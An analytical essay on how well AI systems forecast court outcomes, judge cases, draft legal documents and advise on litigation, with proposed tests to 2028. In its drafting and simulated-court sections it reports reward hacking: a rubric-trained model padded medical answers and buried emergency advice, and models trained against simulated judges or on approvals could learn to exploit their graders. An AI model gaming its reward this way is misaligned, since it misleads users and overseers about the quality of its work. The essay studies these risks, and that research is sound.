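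*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. Developers had released all four models by the start of that term, so the outcomes could not have been in their training data. The models predicted some things surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual accuracy measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from patterns in which justices usually vote together. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

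The 2025 term was probably an easy test. *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* (Nielson, 2026) reports that the Court decided almost every case as most observers had expected, so a model could have done well by repeating the common view.

### Predicting from facts written afterwards

Many studies of "legal judgment prediction" report high accuracy on much more ordinary cases. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argue that few of them predict future judgments, because the models use text that the court wrote when it knew the result. A judge who is about to reject a claim has a reason to mention that the claimant missed two meetings, while one who is about to accept it may leave that out. The description of the facts then reveals the result, and no lawyer could have read it before the decision.

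A model given a judgment without the court's reasoning still sees part of the court's decision, because the court also decides the facts. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, a 2021 benchmark, gave models only the facts section to make the task realistic. As *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains, a judge usually settles the facts only when reaching the judgment, after hearing the evidence from both sides. The parties' dispute is often mostly about which facts to believe.

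In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how well summaries of a claim's facts predict its outcome. The 33,158 claims came from UK Employment Tribunal judgments, and each ended in a win, a loss or something else, such as an order for more evidence. A simple program that counts three-word phrases had an average F1 score of about 0.62 across these outcomes. Law PhD students who specialize in employment law scored about 0.51 with the same summaries.

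The researchers then trained the program on only 200 phrases that a language model had flagged as revealing the result, such as "claimant failed to". It scored 0.56, still higher than the students. So a program can beat specialists without any analysis of the legal merits.

Watson and colleagues offer some reassurance, because a program trained without the 200 phrases still scored almost 0.62. But this doesn't show that the remaining text was clean. When a law professor checked a sample of 30 phrases, the professor agreed with the language model on only 53% of them, so it probably missed many. Deleting phrases also can't undo the judge's choice of which facts to mention. A better test uses documents from before the decision, and when Medvedeva and colleagues tried this in 2021 with the European Court of Human Rights, accuracy dropped. (Some of that drop may have come from information that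 the earlier documents lacked.)

Language models add another source of leakage, since they may have read the judgments during training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) tests for this leakage using questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The Claude models' Brier scores were nearly the same for events before and after their training ended, but a difference appeared when the questions were separated by how heavily people had bet on them. Prominent, heavily bet events were easy for the models to predict if they could have memorized the results, and hard otherwise.

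Famous court cases probably show the same pattern, so old Supreme Court decisions are a particularly bad test of forecasting. Even Stiglitz's careful design may have a gap. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the test term began, but he used other, more advanced models to extract information from the briefs. If the training data for any of those models included the outcomes of the cases, the extracted information could have contained hints about them.

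### Forecasting ordinary lawsuits

Lera and colleagues avoided most of these problems by working with 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. They made a new forecast each time someone filed a document, using only the record up to that point. A language model extracted information from the documents, and a separate statistical program estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They trained the program on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

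The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only about one in twenty forecasts were that confident. Injury and other tort cases were the most predictable, while business, intellectual property and real estate disputes were the least.

The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful information for forecasting, which suggests that a large record helps. Adding detailed information about the facts, the judge and the law firms improved accuracy by up to nine points in easier cases, but not at all in the hardest, where lawyers would most want help. When the researchers compared cases of the same length, forecasts also became no more certain as documents accumulated. The hardest cases may be ones that the law really leaves open, or the parties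 may know things that the record doesn't contain, but Lera and colleagues can't tell which.

They also found that settlements were most common at moderate levels of uncertainty, which complicates the view that clear cases settle. Both very clear and very uncertain cases more often ended in a court decision. A very clear case can end without a trial, through a dismissal or a default judgment against a defendant who never responds. Part of the pattern comes from how the researchers measured uncertainty, since near-certain forecasts usually predicted a win or a loss rather than a settlement.

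Court outcomes can serve as training rewards even when nobody can grade the reasoning. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes this kind of training on news events. The model reads only material from before a cutoff date and gives a probability, which the training program scores against what happened later. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an honest forecast. For example, if an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), while forecasts of 0.50 and 1.00 have expected scores of 0.25 and 0.30.

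The verifiability explanation therefore predicts that AI will improve more at forecasting the outcomes of lawsuits than at choosing what to do in them. AI should also improve faster with common kinds of lawsuit than with Supreme Court cases. Supreme Court outcomes are easy to record, but the Court decides fewer than 60 argued cases in most terms, which is too few to provide much practice.

### Practicing against a simulated court

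According to Karpathy, a system can practice a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score. Litigants can't restart a real case, but a simulation could meet all three conditions. One model would play the judge, another the opponent, and a third would argue the same case a thousand times with different openings.

*Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023) simulated the Supreme Court with nine models, each trained on one justice's opinions, and together they predicted the outcomes of 96 real cases better than chance. But a model trained to win before simulated judges learns whatever persuades them, including arguments that work only because of their mistakes. A chess program can learn by playing itself because the rules of chess determine who won, whereas in a simulated court another model decides.

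The known errors of current models give some idea of what an advocate would learn. If the simulated justices split along ideological lines too often, as they did in Stillwell and Harrington's forecasts, the advocate would learn to write for one side of the Court and miss the narrow technical argument that could have won all nine justices. If the simulated Court reverses by default, an advocate defending the lower court's decision would find that nothing it tries makes much difference.

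A simulated opponent that concedes too easily could do as much damage. In micro1's contract negotiations, models accepted nearly everything the other side proposed. Suppose a model playing the defendant in the $1 million case agrees to pay $750,000, although the real defendant would pay no more than $650,000. An adviser trained against that model would learn to hold out for $750,000 and would go to trial in a case it could have settled. Hu and colleagues note more generally that models often argue persuasively but miss the procedural and adversarial side of litigation.

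Using several models as judges might not help much, because their errors are likely to be similar. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 32 language models with 15 justices on 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and the models' positions were much closer together than the justices'.

Developers can check parts of a simulation against reality. In Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026), an AI gets the facts of a Supreme Court case and the oral argument so far, then predicts what a particular justice will say next. The researchers have the real transcripts and use 20 measures of how realistic the AI's questions are and how useful they are for preparation. But a transcript shows only how a justice reacted to the argument the lawyer actually made, so it can't confirm how she would have reacted to a different one.

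A simulation that produces ten hostile questions could still help a human lawyer even if the Court asks only two of them, because the lawyer can judge which ones are worth preparing for. Training a model with one is riskier, because nobody reviews each of the many thousands of attempts.

### Tests of strategic advice

No published study appears to test whether clients do better when they follow an AI's advice on what to file, what to argue or when to settle. The closest examples test something easier. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a Supreme Court case he had argued and asked it the justices' actual questions. Many of its answers sounded plausible, although it sometimes missed the point of a question. But the justices had been responding to Unikowsky's answers, so Claude never had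 to deal with a follow-up to its own. The exercise also can't show whether Claude's answers would have changed a vote.

An experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, comes closer to settlement advice. Two people bargain over 100 points, and an algorithm predicts what each would get if they failed to agree. If the two predictions add up to more than 100, it recommends that they stop bargaining. Otherwise it proposes giving each person their predicted amount plus half of the remaining points, and either can refuse.

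Under this rule, for the $1 million claim with a forecast of 0.70, a trial would leave the plaintiff with an expected $550,000 and the defendant with an expected $150,000 of the sum in dispute. Splitting the remaining $300,000 equally would give a settlement of $700,000. The advice is only as reliable as the forecast, and it leaves out everything else a litigator considers, such as whether a new motion would improve the client's position.

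Strategy could become checkable where one party has many similar cases. An insurer with 2,000 small claims could pick two approaches that its lawyers consider equally good, such as making an offer before or after the first hearing, and assign them at random. The average results would show which approach works better, which no single case could show. Debt collectors and other companies that sue in large numbers could do the same. These companies would have good reasons to keep the results private, so the data might improve the advice they get from their own models but not the advice their opponents get from other models.

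## Adjudication by AI

The two explanations lead to the most clearly different predictions about judging under legal standards, because there are many published judgments but few agreed answers. A few experiments have given the same case to models and to human judges.

### A war crimes appeal

In an experiment on how judges decide, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn adapted an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A formalist, a judge who decides strictly by legal rules, would follow the precedent and ignore any sympathy for the defendant. The 31 US federal judges who took part did nearly the opposite, while law students given the same materials behaved like formalists.

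In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy didn't, so it resembled the students. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, describes them asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

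It is debatable whether this makes GPT-4o a worse judge. Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that human judges' readiness to depart from rules is a strength, because rules sometimes produce bad outcomes. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. But the resemblance covers only two variables in one case, so students could be right to ignore a defendant's charm and still be worse than judges at everything else. The sample of human judges is also small, with about eight for each of the four versions. Posner and Saran concede that the answer may depend less on AI's progress than on old disputes about what judges should do.

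### A case with a built-in answer

The second experiment concerned a car accident. Suppose two Nebraskans collide in Kansas and one sues the other in a third state. The court has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies, which can matter a lot if one state caps damages. Wyoming courts have a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies, so a Wyoming judge should choose Kansas. South Dakota courts use a standard under which the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies. Here that points to Nebraska, because both drivers live there.

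In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave versions of such a case to 61 federal judges. About 77% followed the law under Wyoming's rule, and fewer than half did under South Dakota's standard. The judges had 50 minutes and realistic materials, but Klerman and Spamann still say there is at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, gave the accident case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard, but some other models made errors. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes Posner's explanation of the war crimes result: "The AI was a formalist." That explanation also fits the results in the accident case.

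South Dakota's test often leaves room for judgment, but the experimenters chose facts that made it point to one state. That gave them an answer key for counting errors, but it also left nothing to dispute, so the result doesn't show that models can handle standards. Both explanations predict that a strong model will do well here, since textbooks cover choice of law thoroughly and a program could mark the answer. Researchers could test contested judgment by making the facts less one-sided, for example by having the drivers live in different states, and checking whether models become less certain as the law becomes less clear.

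The human results also make it harder to defend judges' departures from the law as wisdom. *Silicon Formalism* acknowledges that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using legitimate discretion. But Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary of their article, report that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to decide by the older place-of-accident rule. The researchers found no evidence that sympathy for either party affected the rulings. Many of these judges may have been following a familiar rule in a state where it didn't apply.

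### The official story

Posner attributes models' formalism to their training on judicial opinions. Judges publish legal reasons for their decisions, and a judge who felt sorry for a defendant is unlikely to say so in the opinion. A model therefore learns what Posner calls the "official story" of law, without the motives and institutional pressures behind it. If he is right, training on more opinions would make a model better at writing them without making it decide more as judges do.

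But opinions report facts and results as well as reasons. If sympathetic defendants win more often, a model could learn the pattern even though no judge mentions it. The pattern would be faint, because a judge who has decided for a sympathetic defendant will usually describe the precedents as if they required that result. Pretraining text also includes plenty of writing by people who don't believe that judges simply follow precedent, such as legal realists, journalists and judges' biographers. GPT-4o had presumably learned from some of it, yet it still gave formalist answers when asked to predict what real judges would do.

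Another possible explanation for the models' formalism is that training on checkable answers makes them rigid. Rewarding a model for matching an answer key teaches it to look for the one correct answer and ignore details that don't affect it, such as a defendant's charm. This training may strengthen formalism but isn't necessary for it, because GPT-4o already showed the pattern and came out before developers made heavy use of such training. The perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro don't show whether the training strengthens formalism, because a rigid model and a competent one would both answer correctly on a question with a built-in answer.

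The students don't help separate the accounts either. They had learned law largely from published opinions, as the official story requires, but they had also spent years taking exams that reward applying the right rule. Human feedback could be a third cause, since people who rate a model's answers probably prefer impartial ones. A developer could test these explanations by giving the same model the war crimes appeal after pretraining, after human feedback, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the model already ignored sympathy after pretraining, Posner's account would look much stronger.

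### Rigid and ungrounded judgments

Sentencing is a better test of judgment than choice of law, because a court has to weigh the circumstances of the crime as well as apply the statute. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, all with publicly released recordings or footage. Law professors and practicing lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. The first gives the court's actual decision. The second is rigid, applying the statute without considering the circumstances. The third is ungrounded and argues from the story on legal bases that the record doesn't support.

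A model receives the evidence, the background, the candidate statutes and some comparable precedents. It has to decide on the charge, the disposition (the type of outcome) and the sentence, and give its reasons. The researchers then find which of the three judgments has the closest outcome. A different disposition adds a fixed penalty, and the distance between sentences of s and s′ is proportional to

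|log(1 + s) − log(1 + s′)|

which depends on their ratio more than on the gap between them. Suppose the court imposed 24 months in prison and the rigid judgment imposes 60. A model that chooses 36 months lands closer to the court, and one that chooses 40 lands closer to the rigid judgment. The table counts a decision as a miss if it lands closest to either of the two faulty judgments.

| Model | Charge right | Exact sentence right | Misses in 128 cases | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded |
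|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 89% | 85% | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83% | 74% | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 80% | 76% | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 68% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 37% | 43 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48% | 29% | 58 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33% | 18% | 84 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the kind of failure changes with scale. When the commercial models at the top of the table err, they tend towards the statute's default outcome, while the open-weight models in the last three rows tend towards unsupported grounds. This seems to add little to the evidence that advanced models are formalists, because the stronger model was rigid less often. GPT-5.6 made 7 rigid mistakes and Qwen made 19. Rigid mistakes make up a larger share of GPT-5.6's errors because it made almost no ungrounded ones, and its tendency is based on only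 eight cases.

A model's misses can shift from mostly ungrounded to mostly rigid without further training. When the researchers gave Qwen a system for searching the legal materials step by step, its ungrounded misses fell from 39 to 2, while its rigid misses rose from 19 to 23. The model's parameters stayed the same, so neither its pretraining nor its rewards can explain the change.

The labels are also less informative than they sound. Tu and colleagues compare outcomes without scoring the reasoning, so they label a miss "ungrounded" when its disposition and sentence resemble those of the ungrounded judgment. The model may still have reached them by a reasonable argument.

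### Is 85% too good?

GPT-5.6 matched the recorded sentence exactly in 85% of cases, which is a sign of skill but also suspicious given how much human judges disagree. In Partridge and Eldridge's study, federal judges often couldn't agree on whether to imprison a defendant. Another human judge would probably match far fewer of the recorded sentences than GPT-5.6 did, though Tu and colleagues have no human score for comparison.

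One innocent explanation is that the court had little choice in some of the cases, for instance because the law fixed the sentence. The comparable precedents may also have indicated the usual sentence.

Memorization is a more troubling possible explanation, as it is for forecasts of famous court cases. Cases with public recordings often attract news coverage that reports the sentence. The researchers gave the participants aliases and withheld the outcome, but a model may still recognize a widely reported crime from its facts. They report no test for this. Larger models also tend to memorize more, so memorization could explain some of the gap between the commercial models and the smaller ones. Researchers could check by changing a fact that should change the sentence, since a model that had memorized the case might still give the original sentence.

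Even without memorization, the benchmark uses one court's decision as the correct answer. If that court was unusually lenient, a model that chose the normal sentence would lose marks, and its answer might be closest to the rigid judgment. A model would also score higher if it learned the habits of particular courts.

Tu and colleagues' most useful evidence on the two explanations is their own system, JusticeAgent, which raised Qwen's charge accuracy from 48% to 79% and the share of sentences it got exactly right from 29% to 70%. The system assigns a separate agent to each element of the offense, such as whether the victim's injury was serious, and each agent must support its finding with evidence. Another agent then applies the law to those findings. The system also keeps a library of methods that worked in earlier cases, and it judges each method by whether its own step was sound, not by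 the final score. So checking the parts of a judgment can improve the whole, even when nobody can directly check how those parts were weighed against each other.

The system also depended heavily on the recordings. When the researchers replaced the audio with a written description, the system's average score fell from 81% to 57%, more than twice the loss from removing any other component. If the score fell because the system lost useful evidence, then published judgments lack something that a court relies on, and adding more judgments would not supply it. But the recordings might also have given away more about the result than the descriptions did, for instance through a judge's tone of voice.

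### Persuading an AI judge

Researchers can test an AI judge without knowing the right answer by changing things that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the decision changes. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) varied the advocates. They chose 15 appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American cases came from a set that Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme had compiled to study whether models' legal answers are stable.

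Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. The researchers then paired arguments by different advocates at random and had 20 judges decide, counting each combination of a model and a reasoning setting as one judge. Each advocate appears equally often on the strong and the weak side of a case, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each would win about half the time. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measure a judge's persuadability as

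|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were among the less persuadable judges, but the best advocate still beat the worst between about 65% and 79% of the time when they were judging.

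A good judge should be open to a better argument, so zero is not the ideal score. A low score can also come from a judge that can't tell good arguments from bad ones and decides by something irrelevant, such as which side spoke first. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that this explains some of the low scores. They also gave the advocates the arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates had lost mainly because they missed important points, this should have closed much of the gap. It made little difference when the judges were large commercial models. Presentation may matter as well as content, though a weak advocate may also make poor use of a good point.

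Human judges have similar weaknesses. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order of evidence can sway even professional judges. The danger with an AI judge is that a litigant with enough money could try thousands of versions of an argument on the same model before filing, which nobody can do with a human judge.

Developers could use these tests in training, by penalizing a model whenever its decision changes with the order of the arguments. The check would be easy to run and reliable on a contested question, but it would test only consistency, so a model that always decided for the employer would pass.

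Some models have consistent leanings. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 answers on whether a party should break a contract for a better deal if it can fully compensate the other side. Legal scholars have long disagreed on this question. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising a client rather than judging a case, but an AI judge could have the same kind of leaning. Asking GPT-5 the question a thousand times would produce the same answer each time, but that agreement would not show whether the answer was right.

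### Asking a model what words mean

Some judges have used models for the smaller task of finding a word's ordinary meaning. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked AI models and wrote that judges should consider using them alongside dictionaries. He pointed out that the models had learned from everyday language in many kinds of sources.

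Ordinary meaning should be one of the best cases for the data-abundance explanation, because it is a fact about how people use words, and models have read more examples of that than any dictionary editor. Researchers can also check the answer with a survey. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes one in which 2,800 English speakers said whether things such as buses, bicycles and ambulances are vehicles. Researchers have found that the results correlate significantly both with models' estimates of what the public would say and with how closely the models' internal representations of the words match.

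Later evidence from *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It found only weak to moderate correlations between models' interpretations and people's, and changing the format of a question could completely change a model's conclusion. A weak correlation can still be statistically significant, so this doesn't contradict the earlier evidence. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) is more favorable. In more than 10,000 simulated judgments, some models tracked how ordinary people judge whether conduct is reasonable, even though the text of the law leaves that standard open.

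In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein object that small changes to a prompt or a setting can flip a model's answer, often in ways that would change who wins. They add that even a model that always gave the same answer might not be measuring what English speakers think. They also warn against trusting a model's opinion because it reads well, since a model can write a persuasive opinion without doing the reasoning that is supposed to justify it.

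Pruss and Allen accept for the sake of argument that models could match public opinion, but object that somebody still has to choose what to ask, and that this choice can decide the case. A Florida judge struck down a mask mandate for public transportation partly because a database search suggested that "sanitation" more often means cleaning things than keeping them clean. Researchers who did their own analyses came to the opposite conclusion. Even if a perfect survey found that 60% of people call a bicycle a vehicle, a court would still have to decide whether a rule meant to keep a park safe and quiet should exclude bicycles. Abundant text may eventually give judges a reliable answer to the survey question, but it would leave Hart's question about the penumbra open.

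### The AI arbitrator

Surveys suggest that most federal judges already use AI tools, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Using these tools for drafting or research is very different from letting them decide cases. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes an event where speakers, including Newsom, agreed that models should not make the final decision in a dispute. Posner expects judges to increasingly rely on AI without always admitting it. He thinks it may start deciding disputes in private arbitration, where the parties agree to have someone other than a court settle their case.

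The American Arbitration Association has built an AI system to arbitrate disputes. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that it runs on OpenAI's models and takes only cases argued entirely on documents. A human takes part at every stage, including the final award. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court who works on the project, accepts that the system will make mistakes, as judges do. She argues that, unlike many judges, it will have enough time for its cases.

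Limiting the system to documents avoids some of the hardest parts of judging, such as deciding whether a witness is lying. But documents-only cases can still depend on a contested standard. Two companies may agree on every email they exchanged but dispute whether one of them gave "reasonable notice".

The Association does not appear to have published results on how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft, or on how the awards compare with those in similar cases decided by people alone. A low rate of changes would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the drafts are good or that busy arbitrators approve whatever they receive. If the Association trained a later version on those approvals, the model could learn to write drafts that arbitrators don't question.

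A more useful test would have arbitrators decide some cases before seeing the AI's draft, and have other arbitrators decide the same cases independently. If the AI disagreed with the first arbitrator no more often than the second one did, its decisions would be about as predictable as another human arbitrator's. The parties could then decide whether they prefer the AI for its speed and lower cost. For truly close cases, Posner prefers a human: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

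## What each explanation predicts to the end of 2028

General progress is consistent with both explanations, so better legal AI in 2028 would not by itself favor either. The useful predictions compare parts of the same kind of work, such as applying rules and applying standards in judging. The predictions in the table are derived from the two explanations and from the mixed view, in which pretraining supplies knowledge and checked answers improve how models use it. They are not forecasts by Wei, Karpathy or Kandpal. All the predictions depend on developers continuing to invest in both text and training with rewards.

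| Work | View | Prediction for the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Verifiability | Rubric scores rise faster than lawyers' blind ratings of the same documents | The blind ratings rise as much |
| Drafting | Data abundance | Models draft common public documents better than rare private ones, with or without rubrics | Rubrics let the rare documents overtake the common ones |
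| Drafting | Mixed | Rubrics help most with documents that are common in public text | Rubrics help equally with rare ones |
| Adjudication | Verifiability | Large gains on rules, almost none on standards | Equal gains on both |
| Adjudication | Data abundance | Quality follows the number of published opinions, even on contested questions | Models handle rarely litigated rules better than heavily litigated standards |
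| Adjudication | Mixed | Models set out both sides well but stay worse at choosing between them | They become as good at choosing |
| Strategy | Verifiability | Better forecasts of outcomes, little gain in choosing what to do | Clients who follow AI advice do clearly better |
| Strategy | Data abundance | Weakness wherever the record is private | Good results on private matters without access to private files |
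| Strategy | Mixed | Good choices only for parties with many similar cases and full records | Equally good choices without those records |

### Drafting

A developer can reward a model for meeting a rubric but not for qualities the rubric leaves out. If ease of checking drives progress, rubric scores should therefore rise faster than lawyers' opinions of the documents. Something like this has already happened in medicine. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model with rubrics and had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. When the graders had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%.

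The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, so adding material usually raised the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in clinical consultations. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care did not appear until 2,000 characters into the text.

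The graders in both studies were models rather than doctors, and the pattern may not carry over to law. The closest legal evidence comes from *Vibe Patenting* (2026), which compares a model's marks for patent drafts with a patent attorney's. The correlation was 0.717 for the overall marks but only 0.103 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. Training against that grader could raise a draft's score without giving the owner better protection. However, the two sets of marks for claim strength were close in absolute terms, so the correlation may be low because the drafts didn't differ much.

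Lawyers could test the prediction by comparing documents by leading models from 2026 and 2028 without knowing which is which, while another group scores the documents against rubrics. But noise in the lawyers' choices could make the verifiability explanation look right when it isn't. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, produced at three intended levels of quality. When they compared two documents directly, they chose the one with the higher intended quality 67% of the time. If the 2028 documents were better every time, single lawyers that accurate would still prefer them only 67% of the time, so the improvement would look smaller than it was.

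A panel reduces this problem. If nine lawyers chose independently and each was right 67% of the time, their majority would be right about 86% of the time. The documents should also be similar in length, because Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance.

The data-abundance explanation predicts that models will be better at drafting types of document with more public examples. EDGAR contains many merger agreements, but family companies mostly keep their shareholders' agreements private. Models should therefore draft merger agreements better, even if developers write rubrics only for the shareholders' agreements.

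The mixed view predicts that the rubrics would help less with shareholders' agreements than with merger agreements. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with toy models, the gains from reinforcement learning did not carry over to a kind of story that was almost absent from the pretraining text.

### Adjudication

The verifiability explanation predicts that progress will stall on standards such as reasonable care, because more than one answer can be defensible. Before a developer can train a model on such a standard, somebody has to decide which answers count as right. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal writing, finds that nobody has tested automatic graders on such alternative solutions. A model would learn to repeat the expected answer if the grader rejected them, and wouldn't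 learn which side was stronger if the grader accepted them all.

If the amount of text matters more, a model should do better on a heavily litigated standard than on an obscure rule. For example, courts have written far more about reasonable care in car accidents than about the deadlines in a little-used licensing statute. If checkable answers matter more, the model should do better on the deadlines. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because the two predictions are opposite.

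*Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on magistrate-level writing, could provide some of the material. Four other models grade the answers against official rubrics. Researchers could separate the rubric points that depend on rules from those that depend on standards, and track models' scores on both through 2028. Human judges should regrade the points on standards, since the four graders may share a bias.

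It is tempting to ask instead whether a model disagrees with judges more often than judges disagree with each other. On close cases, this comparison favors the model. Suppose 70% of judges would decide for the employee. Two judges chosen at random disagree with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

A model that always gives the majority answer disagrees with a random judge only 30% of the time. It would look more reliable than a judge even if it had no skill at weighing the two sides. A better test would also have judges rate the model's reasons without knowing their source, and check whether its stated confidence falls in cases where judges disagree.

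### Litigation strategy

Testing strategic advice properly would take a very large number of similar cases. Suppose an insurer faces claims for $1 million, and courts award all of it half the time and nothing otherwise. The results have a standard deviation of $500,000. If AI advice saves the insurer $50,000 per case on average, a randomized trial with an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level needs about

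2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (500,000 / 50,000)² ≈ 1,570

cases with the advice and as many without it. (Settlements would make the results less scattered and reduce the number.) Few insurers have 3,000 claims that large, and many cases filed in 2027 will still be open at the end of 2028. Good training signals for strategy will therefore probably remain scarce, while public court records keep supplying checked outcomes for forecasts.

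Confidential settlements help to separate the explanations, because little public text gives the amounts, but the parties can check a forecast to the dollar. The data-abundance explanation predicts that general-purpose models will forecast these amounts badly. The verifiability explanation predicts that a model would forecast them well if an insurer trained it on its own settlements. But the insurer's files would also give the model more text, so success would fit the data-abundance explanation too. To separate the two effects, the insurer would have to train one copy of the model on the files with the amounts removed and reward another copy for accurate forecasts on the same files.

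### A crossed test

A direct test could compare benefit calculations in a small jurisdiction, where there is little text but answers are easy to check, with contested questions of American constitutional law, where there is a great deal of text but answers are hard to check. Guernsey, a Channel Island with its own benefits system, would be a better choice than the Isle of Man, which has based much of its benefits law on British legislation, because text about Britain would help a model with the Isle of Man.

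| | Guernsey benefits | Contested constitutional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Little | A great deal |
| Task | Calculate payments for 200 invented households | Write memos on 10 questions that divide the federal appeals courts |
| Materials supplied | The rules and all the household's facts | The main cases and the parties' briefs |
| Grader | A calculation program | Nine constitutional lawyers, who don't know who wrote each memo |
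| Human comparison | 20 benefits advisers | 20 appellate lawyers |

The models and the people would get the same materials, including the rules. The test would then show whether a lack of background training data makes a model worse at applying rules it has been given. If the rules were left out, a model that had not been trained on Guernsey's benefit rates would fail simply because it didn't know them.

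Supplying all the facts is equally important, because a test that left some out would mostly measure how well models ask for them. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about SNAP, the main American food-assistance program, and the best model scored 76.93% in October. In the June study, letting models search the web raised their average score from 28.2% to 32.7%, while letting them ask the applicant questions raised it to 52.7%.

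The SNAP results also give some early support to the data-abundance explanation. Models had trouble with local office procedures that agencies haven't published. They averaged 59.6% on work requirements and 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status. The rules on both had recently changed, and Vals AI suspects that the wider public discussion of work requirements helped. But only six questions covered citizenship and immigration status.

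The calculation program needs care too. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) uses an existing conventional tax program to check American tax returns, and PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, publishes free software that calculates taxes and benefits in the United States and Britain. For Guernsey, somebody would have to write the program. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) introduces four experiments on using AI to turn benefits rules into code. For this test, though, two programmers should work separately and compare results, because a model shouldn't help write the program that checks its answers.

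A calculation can have an ambiguous answer if the question leaves out relevant facts. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) uses a question about how much of a couple's property bankruptcy law protects. For one experiment, the researchers specified that the couple were filing jointly, had both chosen the federal exemptions, each owned an unencumbered half of everything and had no other assets. The Guernsey households would need equally complete descriptions.

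For the constitutional memos, nine graders are a compromise between reliability and cost. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The standard formula for the average of n graders who each have reliability r is

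nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.58, nine graders reach about 0.93. They should hold different judicial philosophies, so that they don't all share a leaning.
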